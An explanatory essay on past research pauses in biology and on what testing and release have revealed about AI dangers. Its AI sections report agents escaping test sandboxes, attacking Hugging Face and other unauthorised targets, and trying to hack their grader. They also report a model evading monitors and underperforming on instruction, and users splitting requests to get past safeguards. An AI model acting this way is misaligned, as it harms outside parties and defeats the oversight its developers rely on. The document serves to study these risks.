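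Many scientists protested against the halt, but all of them complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It lasted about seven months, until 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. Nobody had measured the risks by then, so they had to agree on how to work safely without knowing them. They decided to match the precautions to the estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and a few, such as copying DNA from the most dangerous pathogens, would still have to wait. The National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) recommended starting with strict precautions and changing them as knowledge improved. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of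 Health (NIH) issued guidelines that took this approach.

Most of the evidence came after the halt, while research continued under the guidelines. In 1977 specialists in gut bacteria met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review what they knew about K-12, the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*. It survived only a few days in volunteers who swallowed it, and adding genes from harmful bacteria had not made it cause disease. That same year, biologists discovered that most animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, so an animal gene copied straight into a bacterium would seldom work.

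Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin at NIH then tested the danger directly by putting the complete DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents, into K-12 and giving the bacteria to mice. A minute dose of polyoma infects a mouse, so the test could detect even a slight hazard. In results published in 1979, mice that swallowed the live bacteria or were injected with them did not become infected. Some forms of the recombinant DNA did infect mice when injected, though far less readily than the virus itself. The critics Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon argued in *Nature* that these positive results deserved more attention.

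NIH relaxed its guidelines in January 1979 and a year later exempted most work with the K-12 strain of *E. coli*. By the end of 1982, American regulators had approved human insulin made in *E. coli*. The guidelines have lasted much longer than the fears that prompted them. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing them, after nearly 50 years, with a policy that covers all biohazards and requires less paperwork for low-risk research.

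The seven-month halt gave scientists time to agree on precautions, which then gave them time to learn about the risks. They could have learned faster, but the 1976 guidelines required Rowe and Martin to use a maximum-security laboratory, which delayed the experiment that would show whether the guidelines were too strict. The good safety record since then cannot show whether the precautions prevented any harm, because nobody knows what would have happened without them.

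### Genetically modified crops in Britain

In the late 1990s, seed companies wanted to sell British farmers crops engineered to survive a powerful weedkiller, so that farmers could spray a whole field and kill every plant except the crop. Conservation bodies feared that this would remove the weeds and seeds that feed insects and farmland birds. The industry agreed with the government to hold back commercial planting while scientists tested whether this would happen in the Farm Scale Evaluations, which cost the government about £6 million.

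The scientists studied beet, maize, and spring and winter oilseed rape, each on about 60 fields or more. Farmers split every field in two, grew the modified crop in one half and a conventional variety in the other, and treated each with its own weedkillers. Both halves had the same soil, weather and farmer, so a consistent difference between them had to come from the crop and its spraying. The team had calculated beforehand that 60 fields per crop would probably be enough to detect a 50 percent difference in the number of weeds or insects.

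The results differed by crop. In October 2003 the scientists reported fewer weeds, weed seeds, bees and butterflies in the modified beet and spring rape than in the conventional halves. Modified maize had more weeds and insects than conventional maize. Results for winter rape, reported in 2005, showed about as many weeds in the modified crop as in the conventional one, but fewer of the broad-leaved kinds whose seeds birds prefer.

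Banning or approving all the modified crops together would have been wrong for at least one of them. But the maize result had a weakness, because most of the conventional maize had received atrazine or a related weedkiller, and the European Union was about to withdraw these chemicals. The statistician Joe Perry and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2004 and concluded that the withdrawal would reduce the advantage of modified maize but not eliminate it.

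In March 2004 the British government refused genetically modified beet and spring rape and approved one variety of modified maize, with conditions. Bayer, which owned the variety, withdrew it within weeks, saying the conditions made it uneconomic. The experiment changed the official decision, but no modified crop reached British farms.

The narrowness of the question partly explains that outcome. The scientists did not test whether modified food was safe to eat, although many shoppers worried about this, and they counted weeds and insects rather than the birds that had prompted the study. Strictly speaking, they also tested the effects of weedkillers rather than of genetic modification, since a conventionally bred crop that tolerated the same spraying would have had similar effects. The evaluations came close to what health economists call "delay and trial", but they left out much of what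 approval depended on.

### Golden Rice

A delay without a defined question to answer can last much longer. Golden Rice is modified to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills children in poor countries. Researchers announced the first version in 2000, but no country approved it for farmers to grow until the Philippines did in 2021.

In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (2014), Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that the delay in approving Golden Rice lost India about 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade. Their model includes irreversibility and the arrival of new information, which can be good reasons to wait. They calculated that waiting would have made sense only if the government perceived approval as costing at least $199 million a year, and they took that figure as a measure of the opposition's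 power.

The calculation assumes that the rice was ready and that governments were keeping it from farmers. Glenn Stone and Dominic Glover dispute this in *Disembedding grain* (2016). The first version contained too little beta-carotene to be much use, and an improved one followed in 2005. Breeders then had to transfer the trait into varieties that farmers wanted, and in 2014 the International Rice Research Institute reported that yields in trials were still too low. When Wesseler and Zilberman published, the developers had not yet asked any government for approval to sell the rice.

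In *Golden Rice* (2019), the writer Ed Regis replies that regulation also slowed the breeding. Strict rules made field trials difficult, and the cost of approval led developers to commit early to a single genetic line, which later disappointed them. If he is right, regulation contributed to the delay even when developers had not applied for approval.

The 1.4 million figure is best read as the value of having a good product in 2000, when none existed. How much of the loss was due to regulation depends on how soon breeders would have succeeded under lighter rules. Whatever the share, the delay produced little knowledge about safety, because no government had specified what study would end it. In 2024 a Philippine court halted planting again until the authorities could prove that the rice was safe. By then, food regulators in Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States had raised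 no safety objection.

### Making pathogens more dangerous

In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. They wanted to know whether the virus could evolve to cause a pandemic. Critics feared the altered virus might escape from a laboratory or that someone might copy it as a weapon.

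In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day halt to experiments that could make H5N1 bird flu spread more easily among mammals. They wanted time to explain the work's benefits and to let governments review their rules. The halt lasted a year, but nobody used it to measure the chance of a virus escaping from a lab. Fouchier's and Kawaoka's teams both published their methods during the halt, after an American advisory board dropped its objections. The researchers ended the halt in January 2013 because several countries had settled their rules, although those who depended on American funding still had to wait for guidance.

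The United States began a second pause in October 2014, after federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and bird flu samples. The government withheld new funding for gain-of-function research, meaning experiments expected to make influenza or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more harmful or contagious. According to the NIH's director, the pause stopped 21 projects, ten of which later received exemptions.

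This time the pause came with a study of a disputed question, how likely such work was to start a pandemic. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby had estimated the chance at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 for each year of work in one laboratory. Fouchier's estimate for his own laboratory was less than once in 33 billion years. Even the lower of Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures was at least three million times higher than his.

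The government paid a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, $1.1 million to compare risks and benefits. Its report of about 1,000 pages, finished in 2016, could not settle the dispute because there were too few data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes or become infected. Gryphon could only compare altered strains with the natural ones that laboratories already handled, but this comparison still indicated that only a small share of the experiments added much danger. Stopping 21 projects could not supply the missing data on accidents, though compulsory reporting from all laboratories, including those doing routine work, might have.

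The pause lasted just over three years and ended in December 2017, with an extra review for the riskiest proposals (The Verge, *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding*, 2017). In *More tedium to call out*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson writes that nothing published since 2012 comes close to a real analysis of risks and benefits. That is unfair to Gryphon's comparison of strains, but the absolute risk remains as uncertain as he suggests.

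### The American pause since 2025

In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new suspension. Two days later, according to its *Implementation Update*, NIH stopped accepting applications for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and planned to suspend funding for existing projects. A permanent policy was due within 120 days of the order. In September, the American magazine Reason (2025) reported that the government was missing its deadlines.

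The policy (United States Government, 2026) was published on 20 July 2026, more than 14 months after the order. It prohibits federal funding for work that could cause serious harm to society by altering a biological agent in any of seven ways, such as making it spread more easily or reviving an extinct one. A new independent board judges whether less clear-cut proposals fall under the prohibition. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years.

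The suspension lasts until agencies issue guidance and set up the board, so its end depends on these administrative steps rather than on evidence. NIH expects the guidance within 120 days, by mid-November, according to its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), but elsewhere the policy allows 180 days, until mid-January 2027. The policy requires risk assessments of individual projects but does not commission a study of how often laboratories have accidents, a figure that Gryphon lacked ten years earlier.

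The suspension has drawbacks, though nobody has quantified them. It covers 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. In the same article, Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, says the policy's wording is so unclear that it could prove either too lax or too strict. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology objects that the ban will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. One of the society's officers would rather spend money on safer laboratories and training.

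### Mirror life

The July 2026 policy also prohibits funding for mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. Many of the molecules of life can take two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and living things use almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it, and the viruses and predators that limit the growth of ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack it.

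Some researchers once considered making mirror cells a worthy goal. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded nearly $4 million for work towards them, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Several scientists who had hoped to make them changed their minds while investigating the risks. In December 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues, 2024) recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be exceptionally dangerous. A 299-page technical report set out the biology.

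At the time, the group thought it would be at least a decade before anyone could make a mirror bacterium. Glickstein (2026) estimates ten to 30 years in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*. According to *Danger in the mirror* in The Biologist, the signatories do not believe anyone is now trying to make one.

Holding back from making mirror cells also gives up little for now. Mirror molecules could make longer-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can produce them without a mirror cell. *Risks of mirror bacteria*, from JCVI, the American genomics institute that built the first synthetic bacterial cell, recommends that this research continue.

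Since the warning, scientists have met in Paris, Manchester and Singapore, and at a workshop described in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). The UN secretary-general's scientific advisers warned in 2026 that mirror cells might spread through people or the environment with catastrophic results. British government advisers were less certain. According to *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language report from kz24.news, they noted that reversed molecules might help a bacterium evade the immune system but might also make it worse at infecting cells.

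Researchers can safely investigate parts of this disagreement, for example by testing whether immune cells respond to mirror proteins or whether ordinary bacteria can live on the few nutrients that a mirror bacterium could use. But they cannot observe how a whole mirror bacterium competes in soil or in an animal without making one. The evidence that would justify lifting the restriction may therefore never be complete, and the pause could become permanent.

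The microbiologists Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall accept that result. They argued in June 2026 that if an escape could threaten humanity's existence, even a remote chance of one must be taken into account. Wain-Hobson agrees about mirror life but accuses them of inconsistency, since they have defended gain-of-function research that he thinks fails the same tests. One test in their framework is whether an experiment addresses a serious threat to humanity. Flu researchers can at least claim that their experiments do, whereas the reason for making a living mirror bacterium is mostly curiosity.

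### Why some pauses taught more than others

| Pause | Question | Study | What would end it | Who had to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Could altered bacteria spread disease? | Mostly after the halt | A meeting to agree on precautions | Laboratories in a small new field |
| British modified crops, 1999–2003 | Do the crops leave less food for wildlife? | Split-field experiment | The results | A few seed companies |
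| Bird flu, 2012–13 | None precise enough to test | None | Agreement on rules | A few dozen researchers |
| US funding pause, 2014–17 | Do the benefits justify the risks? | Review of existing evidence | A new federal policy | Federally funded laboratories |
| US suspension since 2025 | None | None | Guidance and a review board | Federally funded laboratories |
| Mirror life since 2024 | Could mirror bacteria thrive and spread? | Expert reviews; some safe experiments are possible | Compelling evidence of safety | Any capable laboratory in the world |

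In the two cases that produced the most evidence, some use of the technology continued. British farmers grew modified crops on a few hundred half-fields, and American biologists altered bacteria in secure laboratories. In both cases, the harm from a bad result would probably have been small, so researchers could learn by using the technology. Limited use is not such an easy compromise for bird flu research, because a single escape from a laboratory might be enough to start a pandemic.

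It also mattered whether the findings could change the decision. In 2004, the British government treated three crops differently because their results differed. However, a new finding about laboratory accidents would not by itself end or extend the current American suspension.

Compliance was easiest when only a few people had to agree and they had reasons to. The recombinant DNA researchers knew one another and feared that politicians would impose worse rules, and the seed companies needed government approval anyway. Funding rules do not cover private or foreign laboratories. This gap could defeat the purpose of such rules for mirror life, since a single laboratory anywhere could create the hazard. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* therefore recommends that the United States approach the other scientific powers, especially China, and do the work openly, because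 an agreement only among allies could start the race it was meant to prevent.

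## What has been learned about AI's dangers before and after release?

AI developers can test a model before the public uses it, much as the biologists studied altered bacteria in secure laboratories. Some dangers appear only in use, however, so how much developers can learn by delaying release depends on which dangers the tests reveal.

As of November 2026, the evidence differs by hazard. Tests before release have been good at measuring what a model can do, while public use has shown who abuses it and how. Some hazards were revealed by neither, because the tests themselves went wrong.

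### Hacking tests before release

The clearest warnings from before release concern cyberattacks. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models on small hacking puzzles and has them attack simulated computer networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, solved 73 percent of the expert-level puzzles. No model could solve any of these before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to take over the whole of one simulated company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI thinks a human would need about 20 hours.

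AISI learned this without anyone being attacked. But the simulated networks had no defenders and did not penalize models for setting off alarms, so AISI could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-protected company. The model failed on a second network, which simulated an industrial plant.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model took over the company network in 6 of 10 attempts, up from three, and the industrial network in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the improvement on the company network could be luck, but no model had taken over the industrial network before. Results also depend on how much computing the testers pay for. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and an attacker could pay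 for more.

AISI also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which would almost triple it in a year. By February 2026 it had cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, which would mean nearly sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

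By that point the test could barely measure what models could do. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even though AISI had limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate the length of task they can complete. When a model passes every task, AISI can tell that the danger has reached a certain level, but not how far beyond it the model could go. AISI is now building harder tests with active defences.

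OpenAI rates its own models under its Preparedness Framework. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as "High" for cyber risk. In August it announced that it could not rule out the next level, "Critical", for a coming model called Astra, and on 1 September it confirmed that rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal. A regulator who reviewed models once a year could have missed the change from High to Critical.

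OpenAI's Astra scored 100 percent on a test of building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI thought the model might have seen some of the answers during training, so it made a new test from 20 flaws that had become public between June and August. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had known about.

Tests of safeguards are harder to interpret than tests of ability. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement, but attackers can try again. If each trick had an independent 8.5 percent chance of working, someone who tried ten would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI adds filters and monitoring outside the model, so the actual chance should be lower, but the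 refusal rate alone is not enough to calculate it.

### Biology questions and laboratory work

AISI reports that models also far outscore people with doctorates on its written tests. Those people answered 38 percent of the biology questions and 48 percent of the chemistry questions correctly. But AISI cautions that knowledge alone does not make a model as useful in the laboratory as an experienced researcher.

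Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in February 2026 that tested whether AI models help novices carry out laboratory tasks related to making viruses. Half of the 153 participants could use AI models, while the others had only the internet. About 5 percent of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

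So few people succeeded in either group that the trial could have missed a large effect. Its results are compatible with AI having doubled the success rate, and the AI group did slightly better on four of the five tasks. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, and developers had released stronger ones by the time the results appeared. A null result for an old model is weak evidence about its successors. Such a trial takes months to run and analyse, and AISI's hacking measure has recently doubled in about the same time.

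Anthropic has acted without waiting for proof that its models help novices. According to the American radio station WDBO, the company tightened the safeguards on its newest models so that they give less help with biological work that someone could turn into a weapon. Anthropic also said it had blocked users whose research might have led to such weapons. Laboratory trials cannot measure how many people would ask a model for that kind of help.

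### What limited releases taught

OpenAI made an early attempt at staged release in 2019. It withheld the full version of GPT-2, a program that wrote text, because it feared people would use it for disinformation and spam. It published larger and larger versions over nine months and released the full one in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. By then, outside researchers had built and published a comparable model.

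The delay gave OpenAI time to consult other researchers, but the lack of apparent misuse during those months showed little about the danger of machine-written disinformation. GPT-2's text often strayed off topic, so propagandists had little reason to use it.

In 2026 developers have staged releases by choosing who gets access. Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI offers Astra widely but gives its most advanced hacking functions only to a small group of testers. OpenAI's announcement *GPT‑6 Cyber* (5 November 2026) introduced a version of Astra with further training in security work. This version goes first to approved customers of Daybreak, the company's programme for people who defend computer systems.

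Most of the published results concern what such models can find. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, classed as high severity. They also built working attacks for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. Mozilla had already used several generations of AI models to make Firefox safer. So when a model finds no more flaws, some may still remain, and the next model may find dozens of them.

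OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes how ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, and CERT-EU, which protects the computers of EU institutions, used models from OpenAI and others to review 27 software projects. The software's maintainers had assessed 88 of the possible flaws and confirmed 95 percent of them. That is a low rate of false alarms, although it leaves out reports the maintainers had not yet assessed.

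Society can learn a good deal from these results about the models' benefits and what a skilled attacker could do with one. The results are much weaker evidence about misuse because the developer picked the users.

Selection can also be less strict than it sounds. Fernholz reports in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* that Max Justicz, a robotics executive who looks for software flaws as a hobby, joined Daybreak by uploading a photo of his driving licence. Someone with worse intentions could have done the same. Justicz had GPT-5.6 Sol examine some code he knew, and within two hours it found a flaw that could have let attackers take control of servers running Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux. The flaw has since been patched, and nobody is known to have exploited it.

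Tighter limits also hinder defenders. Justicz believes that OpenAI has since made the models in his tier of Daybreak less useful for finding flaws. Other security professionals complain that the limits hold them back while attackers use freely available models with the safeguards removed. Axios reports that Astra's safeguards may also stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. Losing this work is a drawback of a slow release, and a more serious one if the missed patches would have prevented real attacks.

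### What people did with released models

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a suspected state-sponsored group had used Claude, its main family of models, to carry out much of a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. The group pretended to be doing legitimate security tests. A capability test could have shown that Claude could perform each step, but only actual use could show that spies would combine the steps this way.

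The method then spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. By then every type of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals, was using AI to run attacks in much the same way. Free software that anyone can download now provides much of the necessary machinery. In one case, a group linked to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI tools checked whether security products had detected its malicious software and rebuilt the software if they had. In another, criminals broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its corporate customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. (An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks on its own.)

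Developers can use such cases to improve their defences. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the most dangerous users stood out by how they organised the AI's work rather than by technical skill, and changed its detection systems to look for that. TechRadar's *The most dangerous attacker of the past year looked completely ordinary* reports that the spying campaign of November 2025 got the highest possible risk score, 100, yet used only 30 known attack techniques, about the same number as many medium-risk users. The least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. A filter that counted techniques would have been almost useless, which would have been hard to discover without records of real attackers.

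Banning an account does not always undo the harm. *Houthis used Claude to develop missiles, test-fired rocket* (Raj, 2026) reports that a group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and ballistic missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but others got through because the users hid their purpose and split the work across separate sessions. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the group had built a set of simulation tools that works without Claude and that Anthropic cannot take back.

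The 2019 fears about machine-written disinformation have also been tested for longer. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two campaigns that used ChatGPT. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that the Russian campaign ran a false research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for. OpenAI rated the campaign's impact at five, the second-highest level on its scale, because politicians in several countries had probably responded to it in public. No other campaign the company had exposed in two and a half years of such reports had scored so high. The Iranian campaign began in July 2025 and placed nearly 100 articles in real news outlets under invented names. It had gone on for 15 months when OpenAI published its report, so wide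 use of a technology does not guarantee that anyone discovers a harm quickly.

Even then, some of the evidence was doubtful because it came from the Russian operators' reports to their superiors. CNA notes that the operators had asked ChatGPT to find events they could take credit for without having been involved.

Almost everything known about AI misuse comes from the companies that sell the models. They decide where to look and which cases to publish. Anthropic describes its September cases as the most notable rather than typical misuse. An increase in reported cases could mean more misuse or better detection, as with warnings about medicines. Nobody can calculate a rate of misuse from the cases without knowing how many users the investigators checked. The companies also have mixed motives, since a report of misuse can embarrass them but also advertise their vigilance.

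According to the September report, Anthropic found no malicious use of its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes, except for one case of distillation, which means training another model to copy their abilities. Its safeguards may be working, but attackers had also had little time with these models, since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview only in April. The most skilful attackers may also have escaped notice. Older models were powerful enough for all the other misuse in the report.

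### Accidents during tests

During a test of hacking ability in July 2026, OpenAI's agents left the isolated environment they were supposed to stay in and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible.

On 28 July, AISI spotted unusual data leaving its own research systems. It had run one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent had acted without permission against real people or organisations on the internet, for a total of 19 such actions by AISI's count. AISI contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it.

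The tests were designed to measure how well agents could hack, but both organisations learned by accident that some agents would not stay within the limits of the exercise. OpenAI's test harmed people outside the company, whom it was meant to protect. The hazard did not depend on public use of the models, so a rule that slowed only deployment would not have removed it.

OpenAI designed a test based on the accident. It gave models very difficult or impossible tasks and placed decoys nearby to see whether the models would attack systems they weren't allowed to access. GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the decoys in 56 percent of the tests when OpenAI removed its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. In November, GPT-6 Cyber left an out-of-bounds service alone in 99.93 percent of similar tests, and in all of them when it had safety instructions, according to Help Net Security.

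The remaining 0.07 percent, about one failure in 1,400 tests, still matters because agents do so many tasks. The tests deliberately tempt the model, so failures in ordinary work should be much rarer, but nobody has measured how rare. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical document published with the model, cautions that seeing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

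One reason for that caution is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when researchers told Astra to do badly on purpose and evade the monitoring systems, it could do so unnoticed. These systems read the model's written reasoning, and Astra is less likely than its predecessor to write down anything incriminating. Because Astra was following instructions, the result does not show that it hides its abilities of its own accord. In a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks, however, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as they flagged GPT-5.6 Sol.

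Still, the finding makes any test less reassuring. A high score proves that a model has a dangerous ability, but a model with a low score might have the ability and be deliberately underperforming.

### Releases that nobody can recall

OpenAI and Anthropic run their most capable models on computers they control, so they can ban a user, add a filter or withdraw a model altogether. A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up these options. Anyone can copy the weights, train away the safeguards and run the model privately, where no one sees how it is used, which makes misuse harder to stop and to learn about.

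The best of these open-weight models are not far behind. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on AISI's hacking puzzles as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. On the simulated networks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The gap was four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

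A developer who restricts a dangerous ability may therefore have only about half a year before someone else makes a similar one permanently available. If the gap stayed at four to seven months, open-weight models would match the April version of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. They could take longer, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance. In the meantime, defenders need to find the flaws that such models could exploit, write patches and get people to install them.

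Even developers who intend to publish a model's weights can first offer the model on their own computers for a few months, watch for misuse, and publish only if they find nothing alarming. A few months would probably have been long enough to catch the crude attacks by criminals who carelessly exposed their own servers, but not the fake journalists, who were still placing articles after more than a year.

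## Would slowing AI produce the missing knowledge in time?

If a dangerous ability may become available to everyone within about half a year, delaying one company's release gains little time. Some people in the AI industry therefore want to slow the development of new models as well as their deployment, which they call "pacing". Whether that would help depends mainly on how much safety researchers could achieve in the extra time, which nobody has measured.

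### What the extra time would be for

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months so that developers and outside experts could agree on safety rules. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, still thinks a slowdown made little sense then. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, so studying them to learn about the dangers of later models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

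In July 2026 employees of AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that called for preparations in case a slowdown became necessary, according to thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Concern then grew because OpenAI had for months trained models that could all use what amounted to a shared message board. The company noticed this only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

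Amodei called for a slowdown in September for two reasons. The first was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and progress had sped up sharply since about the summer. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He fears that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

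The Anthropic co-founder believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the work he has in mind, including alignment (making models pursue the aims their developers intend), interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model) and longer testing. Most of this work would build safeguards, though he also expects researchers to learn a great deal from today's models about what can go wrong. They would learn less about misuse, which depends on what other people try. Noahpinion, an economics newsletter, suggests using the time to improve security around biological laboratories, which could reduce the harm from misuse even if nobody learned anything new about AI.

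Other experts doubt that the danger is so close. In June, before the break-in, Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quoted Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, who accused the big AI companies of joining a "hype train". Another critic, Giansiracusa, said the growing share of code written by AI shows that the technology is helpful, and saw no cause for concern. The break-in weakened that argument because it showed that agents could ignore their limits on a large scale, but not how fast their abilities would grow.

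Amodei's forecast will be hard to check. Six to 12 months after his essay is March to September 2027, but if nothing happens by then, he may have been wrong, or companies may have improved their security in the meantime.

### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

On 20 September 2026, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

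During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their isolated environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and tightened its network restrictions. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but this does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit.

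The exercise also helped people outside OpenAI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the exercise uncovered a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Attackers could have used the flaw to run their own code on other people's systems, and Brotli's developers have since released corrected versions.

OpenAI learned a lot in 11 days because it was asking a narrow question it could test immediately, whether its agents could get out. The pause was too short to show whether better training would make them stop trying. On 22 October two outside organisations that study AI risks, METR and Redwood Research, described other weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws that affected its production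 safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed the start of pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. The company is using the time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. Smaller research projects continue. The delay was still in effect as of early December, and Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

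The company is also testing a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make the next generation more capable, though it may use the model for safety work. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend. This would give people time to study each model before using it to develop the next one.

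Both companies kept releasing advanced models after Amodei's September essay. The Bulgarian news site Actualno reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, when it should have begun training their successor. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic has since paused the general release of new frontier models until it can better detect misuse. If so, it is now slowing deployment as well as development. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, suggested slowing deployment alone. He said research is unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would limit misuse by customers, but not accidents during testing like the Hugging Face break-in.

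### How much safety a month of delay buys

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan presents a mathematical model of the choice between speed and safety. In the model, a regulator wants to promise that the risk of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI, will never exceed a monthly ceiling. The regulator also wants to promise that no stage of AI progress will arrive more than 12 months late, so that a rival cannot overtake.

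In the model, a laboratory divides its computing power between serving customers, making AI more capable and researching safety. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that protects against all later models:

monthly hazard = (hazard of running the current model + hazard of advancing to a stronger one) × e^(−S)

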